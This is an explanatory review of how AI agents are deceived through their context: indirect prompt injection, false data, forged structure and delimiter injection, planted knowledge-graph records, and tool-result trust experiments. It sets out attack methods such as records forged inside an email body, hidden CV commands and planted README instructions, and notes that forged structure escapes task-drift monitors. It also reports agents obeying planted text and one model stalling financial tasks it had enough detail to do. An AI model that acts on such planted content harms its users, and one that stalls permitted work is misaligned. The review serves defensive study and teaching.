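# Structured context as an attack surface for deceiving AI agents

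## What does an AI agent read, and what counts as deceiving it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on what the tools return. A chatbot can answer from its training and its user's messages, but an agent that handles someone's email also has to read that email, much of it written by strangers. Everything the model reads before its next step makes up its context: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, tool results, and notes kept from earlier sessions. Anyone who can place text in that context has some chance of steering the agent. Security researchers call all the places where an attacker can do this the attack surface.

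Much of what an AI agent reads is structured context, which is material that reaches the model in a recognised form or from a recognised source, such as a database record or a calendar service's reply. Developers supply it because agents need it to do useful work. Experiments are needed to determine whether the form itself makes hostile content more effective.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose Maria asks her email assistant to find out whether the plumber has offered a time on Thursday, and to accept if her calendar is free. The context already holds the system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and lists its tools, and Maria's request follows it. The surrounding software sends the whole context to the model, which produces a short text naming a tool and its arguments, here a mail search for "plumber". The software, not the model, runs the search and appends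 the result to the context. The model then receives the whole context again and produces the next step. The remaining steps are a calendar lookup, a reply to the plumber, and a message telling Maria that the visit is booked. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle, which repeats until the model determines that the task is complete.

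Maria may see only the last message. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly as one that people check far less often than it acts. A person can usually catch and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may have acted on the same error several steps before anyone looks.

Outside material enters the loop through several channels. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request and adds the best matches to the context. A tool result is whatever a program returns when the agent calls it, such as a web page or a weather report. A database query returns the records that match a condition, such as all unpaid invoices. Staff, customers or other programs may have written those records. Memory consists of notes that the agent saves in one session and reads in another, so text from one conversation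 can persist into later ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, class tool results as untrusted and retrieved content as partially trusted, and note that most work simply trusts retrieved content.

Many of the connections now run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data sources. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the release notes for its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a tool return its result as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, and declare in advance what type of value each field will hold. Software can then check that a temperature field contains a number, but this check cannot establish whether the number is right or who supplied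 it.

### Who writes which field

The mail search in Maria's case might return this record:

```json
{
  "email_id": "msg_4127",
  "received": "2026-11-30T09:14:00Z",
  "sender": "office@hillside-plumbing.example",
  "subject": "Thursday visit",
  "body": "Hello Maria, we can come on Thursday at 10:00. Does that suit you?"
}
```

| Field | Who sets the value |
|---|---|
| email_id | mail service |
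| received | mail service |
| sender | mail service |
| subject | whoever wrote the email |
| body | whoever wrote the email |

Choi and colleagues make the same distinction. A trusted field holds a value that the tool or service sets by its own logic, and the field names also come from the service. Outsiders can write anything in the subject and the body.

In real email, a field set by the service can contain the sender's words. Google's *REST Resource* page for Gmail messages lists a field called "snippet", which the service fills with a short part of the message text. Gmail also records when a message arrived, and Google calls that time "more reliable than the Date header", which the sending side sets. The sending side also supplies the sender's address, so the receiving service has to test it. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) specifies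 a header field where the receiving side can record the results of those tests. If a mail tool passes on the address but drops the test results, the agent has less information than the mail service had. The missing information is provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and who could have changed it.

The table's division is also much weaker by the time the model reads the record, because software first flattens the entire context into one sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model processes. This includes role-labelled messages. In the words of Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". In an example from OpenAI's (2025) guide to the format of its gpt-oss models, a single string contains the developer's instruction to use a friendly tone, a user's question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's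 tool call and the JSON that came back. Reserved markers show where each message starts and ends and which role it has. The roles are ranked for cases where instructions conflict, with tool output at the bottom.

That ranking is an instruction hierarchy. The model learns it in training, and no separate program enforces it. The reserved markers only separate one message from the next. Within the tool's message, only quotation marks, commas and braces separate the plumber's sentence from the service's timestamp, and anyone can type those characters.

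### What a database does differently

Databases once had a similar weakness, and their designers found a cure. Suppose a program looks up customers by surname in SQL, the standard language for database queries, and a careless programmer builds the query by pasting the surname into the text of the command. SQL uses the apostrophe to mark where a piece of text ends, so if the surname is O'Brien, the database takes "O" for the name and tries to interpret the rest as part of the command. The result is usually an error message, but an attacker who chooses the characters carefully can make the database run a command of their own, which is called SQL injection.

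With bound parameters, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database works out the command's structure before it processes the surname, so no characters in the surname can change that structure.

A language model has no such placeholder. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that models predict the next token from the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instruction and data. Developers can mark the data, train the model to give it less weight, or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C argues that these measures all try to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one, and that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. David C advises treating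 the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing, and limiting those privileges.

The comparison makes databases look safer than they are, because bound parameters protect the command but don't ensure that the data is true. A correctly written query will store a wrong bank account number and return it to everyone who requests it.

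### Injected instructions, false data and forged structure

An injected instruction is a command hidden in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a command in a CV for the screening system to approve the candidate. In Maria's inbox, it could be a sentence in a newsletter telling the assistant to forward her invoices to an outside address. The attack is called "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model.

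In early 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues published the first description of prompt injection through retrieved data, *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, people had mostly thought of prompt injection as something users did to a model by typing to it. Greshake and colleagues instead planted instructions in sources that an application was likely to retrieve. The attacks worked against Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as code-completion engines and their own test applications. In one demonstration, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser read the page a user had open, and text that human visitors couldn't see still affected the model. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw email assistants that would pass a malicious message on to new victims, and injected text that would survive in an application's memory. The systems they tested are long out of date, but Syed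 and colleagues give much the same diagnosis in their September 2026 review, that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions.

False data can deceive an agent without containing a command. For example, Maria receives an email that falsely says the plumber has changed banks. The next time she asks the assistant to pay the plumber's bill, it follows her instruction but uses the wrong account number, so the money goes to a stranger. Wang and colleagues include a case in which the user has told the agent what to do in each kind of weather, and a fake weather report makes it follow the instruction for the wrong weather.

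When an attacker forges structure, the model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted fields or records. Choi and colleagues, who named this attack agent data injection, give the example of a stranger's email whose body imitates the layout of the mail tool's output. The model reads part of that body as a second email from Alice's address, although the mail service delivered no such email.

Choi and colleagues define the difference by where the attacker's words end up. In slightly simplified notation, let I be the instructions, T the trusted data and U the untrusted data. The attacker can add a text A only to U. The attack has worked if the model's output is almost what it would have been with A somewhere else:

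```
injected instruction:   LLM(I, T, U + A)  ≈  LLM(I + A, T, U)
forged structure:       LLM(I, T, U + A)  ≈  LLM(I, T + A, U)
```

Their scheme has no line for false data, and it is instructive to see why. There the model leaves A in U, where it belongs, and relies on it anyway. Nothing has been misfiled, so a perfect barrier between instructions, trusted data and untrusted data would still let the wrong bank account through. (Choi and colleagues use "indirect prompt injection" as the umbrella term for injected instructions and forged structure alike, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

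The distinction affects how well defences work. Wang and colleagues tested defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Progent and Melon, two defences that work on an agent's tool calls, cut attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool to nearly zero. They made little difference when the attack altered a parameter or invented a fact, because the user had in effect requested the resulting call.

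The categories overlap. "Please use our new account from now on" is both a request and a false claim. Not every outside command is an attack, since Maria may well tell her assistant to follow the steps in the plumber's email. Wang and colleagues use the term "context-dependent tasks" for jobs like this, where the next action depends on what the agent finds, and they judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed cannot support them. Whether content deceives an agent therefore depends partly on what the user authorised. Content deceives an agent when it leads the agent to an action that the user did not intend, or would not have intended had they known the facts. Users who leave more decisions to the agent give attackers more opportunity. In the banking tasks of *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the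 action open and 13.9% when the request was fully specified.

### Attack success rate and utility

Most experiments in this field measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their aim, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes correctly. The usual test environment is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace, with 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. It measures utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a task counts only if the agent completes it and the attack leaves no side effects.

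*CT0* (October 2026) shows why attack success and ordinary task completion should be reported together. Without a guard, an agent running on the paper's own S2 model carried out the attacker's goal in 16 of 64 attacked runs (25%) and completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks (72%). One guard reduced successful attacks to 4 of 64 (6%), but also reduced completed tasks to 13 of 32 (41%). A different guard allowed only 2 successful attacks, and the agent still completed 22 tasks, so the larger loss was avoidable. The samples are small and cover only two fixed attacks, so the difference between 4 and 2 successful attacks means little, but the difference between 13 and 22 completed tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

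A low attack success rate doesn't prove that an agent is safe, because an agent that does nothing would score zero. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, under its default prompt. But in the transcripts, it often put off financial actions when the request left out details, and the experimenters had to tell it that it had enough information to proceed. Incompetence can also lower the rate. Among the 2024 models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. High utility alone doesn't prove safety either, because an agent can complete all of its user's tasks and all of an attacker's.

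Even the pair of numbers holds only for the attacks tested. *AutoDojo* tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which it treated as a frontier model in June 2026, with a filter called PIGuard in front of it. With the filter, a fixed set of attacks never succeeded, but utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the benchmark generated new attacks against the filtered agent, 8.2% of them got through.

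## Is the same content more deceptive when it arrives in a trusted form?

A richer context can make an agent easier to deceive for reasons that have little to do with form. The simplest reason is that more people can write in it. To steer a chatbot, an attacker has to get text into the user's message. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, point out that with an agent the attacker can also write a tool's description or control what a tool returns. Suppose Maria connects her bank account to her assistant so that it can check which bills she has paid. Anyone who sends her a small payment can then put text in front of the model by writing it in the memo line. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, planted text in this kind of field and in 35 other places, including restaurant reviews, meeting invitations and comments on proposed code changes.

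As agents receive more context, they base more decisions on metadata, such as who sent a message or whether a check has passed. An attacker who can fake one of these values may not need to make anything else convincing. Choi and colleagues got coding agents to merge a malicious change by faking the record of earlier steps. The agents asked the user for approval, but the on-screen explanation repeated the model's mistake and made the merge look safe.

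Both effects can occur even if a model is no more likely to believe a false statement when a tool returns it. To test whether the form itself makes a statement more believable, researchers have to keep the content fixed and change only how it arrives. Several tried this in 2026, and their results conflict.

### Does passing through a tool add evidence?

It should not, according to Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. Their paper, from January 2026, is a philosophical argument about how developers build agents, and it contains no experiments. It starts from the idea of warrant, which is whatever justifies accepting a proposition P:

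```
warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩
```

Here O is the set of observations that support P, and I is the set of rules that lead from those observations to P. A step in an agent's work strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Passing a claim through a tool does neither by itself. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported claim enters a tool and comes out with the status of an observation, even though nothing in the process has added support.

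The main example is an agent with a tool called a risk expert. The agent asks the tool how risky a task is, and the tool passes the question to a second language model, which answers that the risk is high. The surrounding software then adds this answer to the context under the same role label as a reply from a database. When the agent cites the expert's finding to justify its decision, it is relying on another model's guess.

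An agent can do the same thing to itself through its memory. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, describes an agent that reads half a conversation, concludes without checking that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves that conclusion. Four days later, in a new session, the agent queries its memory about the customer, and the memory store returns the note with a record number and a timestamp. The note now looks like the result of a lookup, although the conclusion is still unchecked.

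To prevent this, Romanchuk and Bondar want developers to sort tools into three types. Observers report the state of the world, as a sensor does. Computations transform existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting them. Generators produce new claims, and their output should never count as an observation. Most agent frameworks don't distinguish between these types. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes circular justification inevitable, and that a better model would not remove it because the agent lacks an observation, not intelligence. Their proof sketches one loop in which a model's claim gains support from another model's claim. This shows that these designs permit circular support, not that every agent built this way falls into it.

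Romanchuk and Bondar's typing has a gap that matters for security. They class a database query as an observation because it "returns actual external world state". A query does reveal what the database contains, but whether a record is true depends on who wrote it, and their scheme would give an attacker's record the highest standing. Their own principle gives a better answer, which is that retrieving a record adds only the observation that the record exists.

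One can also object that the channel is sometimes evidence that the content is true. If a calculator has been right on nearly every earlier call, a model has good reason to accept its next answer and to trust calculators more than strangers. It would be a mistake to extend that trust to a sentence that a tool merely passed along, but whether models do this is an empirical question.

### The invented sanitiser

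The most dramatic results come from *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), which used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as nodes joined by labelled links. The graph describes software in actual use and has about 42 million nodes. Some nodes stand for functions or packages, and some links record which function calls which. AI agents query the graph through MCP to answer questions about the code. The tool connections shared one database login with no separate permissions for each user, so anyone with an authenticated session could also write to the graph.

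In their central example, the researchers added three nodes, linked so that each function appeared to call the next: one that receives a user's request, one that sanitises the input, and one that runs the database query. The sanitiser would protect the program against SQL injection, but it doesn't exist in the code. Before the change, an agent that looked for the request handler found nothing and said it couldn't confirm any protection. Afterwards, it followed the links, found the sanitiser and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated". The agent's reasoning was sound in both cases. The planted records contained only false data and no commands.

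There were five other scenarios. In one, the agent recommended a fake new version of a software package from a download address the attacker controlled. In another, it reported that the company was collecting its security logs, which in fact went to the attacker. In a third, the researchers hid a malicious library two steps down a chain of dependencies, and in a fourth, they presented insecure code as the organisation's usual pattern. In the last, they changed the properties of a genuine function, without adding any nodes, so that it was marked as reviewed by a security team.

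To measure how often models accept such claims, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues replaced the production graph with a query tool that returned the same poisoned records whatever the query. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about whether the path was protected against SQL injection. They tested nine models released between 2024 and early 2026, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 30 trials each. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. A repeat with a live poisoned database gave nearly the same result, and the fake package fooled the same nine models in all 270 trials.

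The acceptance count is slightly generous. The raters moved six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers from mixed to accepting because the model had said yes and added caveats. If those six still counted as mixed, its acceptance rate would be 80%, and the other eight models would stay at 100%.

The wording of the question made a far larger difference. When the researchers asked three models for an open-ended analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mostly hedged where the earlier question had forced them to commit, so the drop doesn't show that they detected the deception. But the 100% figure applies to a particular kind of request, in which the user names one source and demands a verdict from it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues regard such direct questions as the most common way people use these agents.

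Models also rejected some content on its merits. When the poisoned graph presented plainly insecure code as an established pattern, the three models tested went along with it in only 0–20% of trials. The quality of the forgery mattered too. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues defined four levels of attacker skill and compared tool results with the same kind of information pasted in as text:

| Attacker's skill | Claude Sonnet 4.6, tool / pasted | GPT-5-mini, tool / pasted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tool / pasted |
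|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: the function has a suspicious name | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Basic: plausible name, but details such as the file type are wrong | 32% / 0% | 30% / 0% | 15% / 0% |
| Competent: correct naming and a reference to a known security standard | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Expert: invented code reviews, tests and audits as well | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

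Delivering a claim in a tool result lowered the quality of forgery an attacker needed, by a full level for two of the three models, but it didn't make every claim acceptable.

What the study can't establish is whether AI agents are unusually gullible, because it had no human baseline, as Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge. A security analyst who ran the same query and saw a properly named function in the right place might well have said yes too. The models had one source and an instruction to use it. (With a second tool that searched the source code itself, most of them noticed the contradiction.)

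### Pasted text and tool results compared

In tests by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, accepted the invented sanitiser in 0% of trials when the information was pasted in as text and in 100% when a tool returned it. The researchers report both figures for eight of their nine models. Four of the eight (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) accepted pasted text in 20% of trials or fewer and tool results in all of them. The other four barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 97% to 100%, and GPT-4o accepted the claim every time in both conditions.

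There are two reasons to doubt this apparently strong evidence that the channel itself creates trust. The first is that the 0% rate for pasted text depended on the names of the planted functions. In some trials, those names had a prefix marking them as part of a security test, so that the researchers could find and delete the functions later. With the prefix, GPT-5.1 accepted the pasted claim in all 20 trials, though such a label should, if anything, make it more suspicious. A rate that moves from 0% to 100% with a change of name is a poor measure of how cautious the model is about pasted text.

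The second reason is that the two conditions differed in more than the channel. In the pasted version, the prompt gave the model the role of a security reviewer, described the call chain in one sentence and asked for a judgement. In the tool version, the user told the model to check the code graph, and the model chose to call the tool and received JSON records. A model that has just followed an instruction to consult a source may rely on it for that reason alone.

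Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran a factorial experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6, varying four features in every combination to separate their effects. They varied whether the claim came in a user message or a tool message, whether it was plain text or JSON, whether it came with a description of the data's structure, and whether the system prompt described an agent. Each of the 16 combinations had 10 trials. All eight combinations with a user message scored 100%, as did all four with JSON in a tool message. The four with plain text in a tool message scored 40%, 70%, 90% and 100%.

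For this model, the tool message never raised acceptance, which was already at its ceiling, and sometimes lowered it. JSON brought the rate back up. Perhaps loose prose looks out of place where the model expects data, but 10 trials per combination are too few to tell. The experiment also can't explain why GPT-5.1 and three other models accepted the claim mainly when it came from a tool, because the researchers didn't run it on them.

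Bronder's study shows how much depends on what one compares the tool result with. Bronder, an independent researcher, asked Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, for the colour code assigned to an item. The model could name one of three codes or abstain, and on the trials that mattered the only code in its context was wrong. In the first experiment the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, and in none of 22 when the assistant's own earlier message did. A second run found the same gap, at 7 of 24 against 0 of 24. (The tool-result rate had halved in four days, for reasons Bronder could not identify.)

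Bronder then compared the tool result with a JSON record that had the same fields but was pasted into the user's message as ordinary text. The prompt announced both records in advance. Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it came in the tool result and in 60 of 60 when it came in the pasted record, so the tool result had no advantage. It had seemed to carry special authority in the earlier experiments because they compared a record with an unsupported remark, and the model preferred the record.

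The high rates in the last experiment are not surprising, since the model had instructions to treat both records as available context and no indication that either was false. But they show that a false record can mislead a model without a tool. Bronder also tried a tool result whose extra fields marked the record as unchecked. These labels did not make the model harder to mislead, as it still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, but they reduced its use of correct records from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12.

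Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, cover more models and more kinds of tool. They let agents search the web, request document summaries from a second model, or run calculations as code. Then they changed the relevant part of what came back, so that a search about the German chancellor might name a former one. For six mostly small models of 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B, they also supplied the same false content as information from the user. The table sets their results beside those of the other two studies:

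| False content | Models | As a tool result | As pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sanitiser (Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues) | GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Invented sanitiser | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% |
| Invented sanitiser | GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong colour code (Bronder) | Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 100% |
| Altered search results (Yang and colleagues) | six models | 75% | 77% |
| Altered summaries | six models | 39% | 37% |
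| Altered calculations | six models | 40% | 2% |

The channel made almost no difference for search results and summaries, but an enormous difference for calculations. A plausible explanation is that a model can redo a calculation, and tends to when a user gives it a suspicious answer, but relies on the code executor after calling it. Yang and colleagues caution that their conditions also differed in whether the model had tools available and in how the exchange ran, so this comparison too doesn't isolate the effect of the channel.

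Yang and colleagues found that models relied heavily on altered search results and gave little weight to who had supposedly published them. This suggests that a trusted appearance was not what made the false content persuasive. The researchers attached one of four source names to the results and told the models to take the labels into account. The models adopted the false answer in 72.2% of cases with a Reuters label, 72.0% with a Reddit label, and 75.4% with no label. A label rating the result's reliability as low reduced this to 70.3%.

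More capable models are not clearly safer. In a smaller test of search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the false answers. Of the questions they had answered correctly without a tool, they adopted the false answer on 33–40%. Across the 14 models in the main experiment, larger ones generally adopted false content less often, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the opposite pattern in agents built on open-weight models, which were given a graph neural network, a specialised classifier for linked data. The agents adopted its output wholesale, the stronger ones even more completely.

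In these experiments, some models accepted some claims far more readily from a tool, particularly when they had given the tool a task they could have done themselves. In many other cases, the false content was so persuasive in any form that the channel could add little. The results therefore don't support the general claim that a trusted form makes content more deceptive.

### Obeying and believing

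All of these experiments concern claims, but a model can also be misled by a command. An agent obeys content when it carries out an instruction in it, and believes content when it uses a statement in it as though it were true. Both words describe behaviour, since researchers see only what the model writes and does. "Believing" can be an especially loose description. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which two Qwen3 models from 2025 reported a false calculation in their final answers. The models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of those runs and contained the right number in 64–73%.

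An instruction hierarchy teaches a model not to follow instructions in tool content, but it doesn't directly address whether that content is true. Models may therefore obey tool results less than other text but believe them more. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second.

Syed and Yasaei tested whether ten open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025 would obey the same malicious instruction when it was placed in the user's message or somewhere in the tool material. In their main comparison, the model had the same tools available in both conditions. Seven of the ten models obeyed the instruction clearly less often when it was in the tool material. When it was in a tool's output, models trained specifically for agent work obeyed it 19 percentage points less often than when it was in the user's message, and general-purpose models obeyed it 27 points less often.

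But tool material is not all alike. A tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does, turned out to be much more dangerous than its output:

| Location of the instruction | Models trained for agent work | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's description | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| Tool's output | 6.7% | 16.7% |

The two rows use different sets of attacks, so part of the gap may come from the cases themselves, but the gap held for nine of the ten models. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data. Both are structured context from the same tool, so the amount of structure can't explain the difference, but a description is meant to tell the model how to behave.

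Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern across a much wider range of locations. Their October 2026 study used 30 long tasks in coding, everyday tool use and office work, and 24 malicious goals such as deleting a file or sending money to a stranger. They wrote each instruction in a fixed way and placed it at the start, middle or end of each of 36 locations. They used a script, rather than another model, to check whether the attack had worked. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the planted text, so differences between locations can't be explained by the agent failing to read it.

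The eight models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, released in 2026. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction in a README or TODO file 2.6 times as often on average as the same instruction in a code or data file. A README introduces a software project, and a TODO file lists the remaining work. Guo and colleagues call this uneven pattern the trust region effect. They note that they infer trust from behaviour and have not measured it inside the model.

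The average conceals a good deal. These are GPT-5.4's rates for each type of malicious goal:

| Malicious goal | README | TODO | Code files | Data files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file for later collection | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Add code open to SQL injection | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy a sensitive system file | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Write code that discriminates between applicants | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
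| Add a dangerous shortcut to the command line | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Delete a sensitive system file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fetch a hostile web page and follow it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly the whole effect comes from the first two rows. Averaged over the other five rows, the rate is about 2% in the README and TODO files and about 3% in code and data files. Location seems to have mattered when the request could pass for ordinary programming work, and hardly at all when GPT-5.4 would refuse or ignore it wherever it appeared.

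Attacks in prose files worked better than attacks in data files, which fits poorly with the theory that structure breeds trust. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The group of data files included some plain-text documents alongside the spreadsheets and JSON. Every coding task also began by telling the agent to look over the project, including any documentation it came across, so the user had pointed it towards the README. The more dangerous files were probably more dangerous because of their purpose. People write README and TODO files to tell a programmer what to do, and an agent that ignored them would be bad at its work.

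The danger of prose also varied with its source and position. In the everyday tasks, GPT-4o followed instructions on web pages and in reviews 55–64% of the time, depending on the type of goal, but instructions in emails only 19–36% of the time. Text at the end of a document worked more often than text at the start (51% against 40%), perhaps because it was closer to where the model chose its next action.

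The agent's model mattered more than any of this. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed the planted text in at most 2.6% of cases in each of the three settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from 2026, obeyed it in 67% of cases in coding and 65% in office work. The low figures come from one fixed wording of the attack, and an attacker who adjusted it might do better. Even so, they show that obedience to planted text varies between agents. When attacks on GPT-5.4 failed in the everyday tasks, the model ignored the instruction two thirds of the time and explicitly rejected it the other third.

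The evidence for the second half of the idea, that models believe tool content more, comes from the altered calculations and the four models that accepted the invented sanitiser mainly when it came from a tool. None of these studies varied both the channel and the type of content on the same models. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Beyond Instruction Override*, where they compared commands with several types of false claim while keeping the source and the harmful result fixed.

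One of their 90 cases concerns a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, and the user tells the agent to follow that record. The buyer, who wants $1,074.99, controls only the evidence attached to the dispute. That evidence can simply demand the larger sum, or it can give the agent a false reason to pay it. Zhang and colleagues count both as attacks, because they define an attack by authority and not by wording: the buyer is trying to influence a decision that belongs to the platform. They tested five models from 2025 and early 2026: two versions of Claude Sonnet (4 and 4.5), GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The table gives the average success rate over all the cases, with the refund as illustration:

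| Type of planted content | In the refund case | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False rule | Policy adds repair costs to the refund | 21.2% |
| False limit on what is possible | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% |
| False fact | The authorised total is the larger sum | 18.6% |
| Command | Pay the larger sum | 15.0% |
| False consequence | A smaller refund will lead to a payment dispute | 13.7% |
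| False reading of the data | The displayed total leaves something out | 12.4% |

These models accepted false rules and facts somewhat more often than they obeyed commands, and they accepted false predictions and false readings of numbers they could see less often than they obeyed commands. The differences are a few percentage points. In every case, the user had already told the agent which source should decide the answer, which makes the task easier than much real work, where nobody specifies this.

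A clearer difference appeared in how the agents resisted. Zhang and colleagues had another model label the transcripts of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted a command, it explicitly identified the text as manipulation 69% of the time, compared with 38% for GLM-5. Both models did this least often for false facts or false readings of the data, where they usually followed the correct record without mentioning an attack. Someone who relies on an agent's warnings to detect attacks would therefore learn about commands much more often than about false claims.

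## How can ordinary text pass for trusted structure?

An attacker needed write access to the code graph to plant the invented sanitiser. Someone who can only post a comment or send an email can't edit records, and their text arrives in a field open to any outsider. But the model has to infer where that field ends. If it gets the boundary wrong, it can mistake part of a comment for a separate record, with an author or identifier that the service never supplied.

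In their July 2026 paper on this attack, agent data injection, Choi and colleagues assume that the agent, its tools and the services behind them all work as designed, and that the attacker can only write content that the agent will later read. The attacker also has to know how the agent lays out its data. This is a real obstacle, but the researchers worked out the layout for every product they attacked. Many agents expose it because they show their tool results to the user or run on the user's own machine, and some have public source code. When a company assembled the data on its own servers, the researchers had to get the model to reveal the layout. They describe this as the hardest case and say success isn't guaranteed.

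### How parsers and models find boundaries

A delimiter is a character or sequence that marks where one piece of data ends and the next begins. In an agent's context, delimiters separate one tool call and its result from the next, one record from another within a result, and one field from another within a record.

A parser, the part of a program that reads structured data, finds these boundaries by fixed rules. The apostrophe in O'Brien can break a badly built SQL query, but a lookalike character would not. Programs can therefore protect themselves by escaping, which means marking each delimiter inside someone's text so that the parser treats it as ordinary text. If the plumber's email to Maria contains quotation marks, the mail tool escapes them when it writes the JSON, so any parser will find one email with one body.

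A language model infers where fields and records begin and end from patterns it learned from examples, rather than by applying escaping rules. An escaped quotation mark still looks much like the end of a field, particularly if the text after it looks like the start of another. The model may therefore read two emails where there is only one, even when the tool's output is correctly formatted. Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection, because the attacker's characters don't have to match the real delimiters, only resemble them closely enough to mislead the model often enough.

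When the data is JSON, its structure arrives intact and a parser would read it correctly, but the model misreads it. The tools that web agents use to read a page reduce it to a simple list without escaping anything, so an attacker can include genuine delimiters, and a strict parser might go wrong as well. *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis of the research by the Vietnamese security company FPT IS, claims that the model correctly reads a structure that someone forged before it arrived, which is wrong for JSON but closer to the truth for web pages.

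*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) provides independent evidence that models infer structure from appearance. The study wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role markers, such as those for a user's message or the model's own reasoning. It then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to tell which marker was present. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. When a text's style conflicted with its marker, style outweighed the marker, and injected text registered internally as the role it imitated. The experiment tested whole messages, not the fields inside a tool result, but Choi and colleagues' results suggest a similar weakness there.

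### Why the agent still seems to be doing its job

Forged structure adds to the trusted data T but leaves the instructions I unchanged, so the agent continues with the user's task. It summarises the reviews or checks the code as requested, but relies on data that contains a wrong value. A monitor that checks whether the agent has abandoned the user's task will not detect the attack.

Choi and colleagues distinguish their attack from one on CV screening, in which applicants hide invented experience in a CV to sway the model that reads it. In the CV attack, the model correctly treats the hidden text as part of the CV, so the text is false data in the terms used here.

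The two attacks are harder to tell apart in practice than in the notation. The definition compares only the model's outputs, and a model could produce the same output for a different reason. For example, if a comment says in plain words that the project's maintainer recommends a certain command, a credulous model might run it without misreading any structural boundary. An experiment has to vary the structure to show that it matters, and Choi and colleagues did this in part of their model test.

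### A button, an author and a tool call

Before running that test, the researchers demonstrated the attack on products that people actually use.

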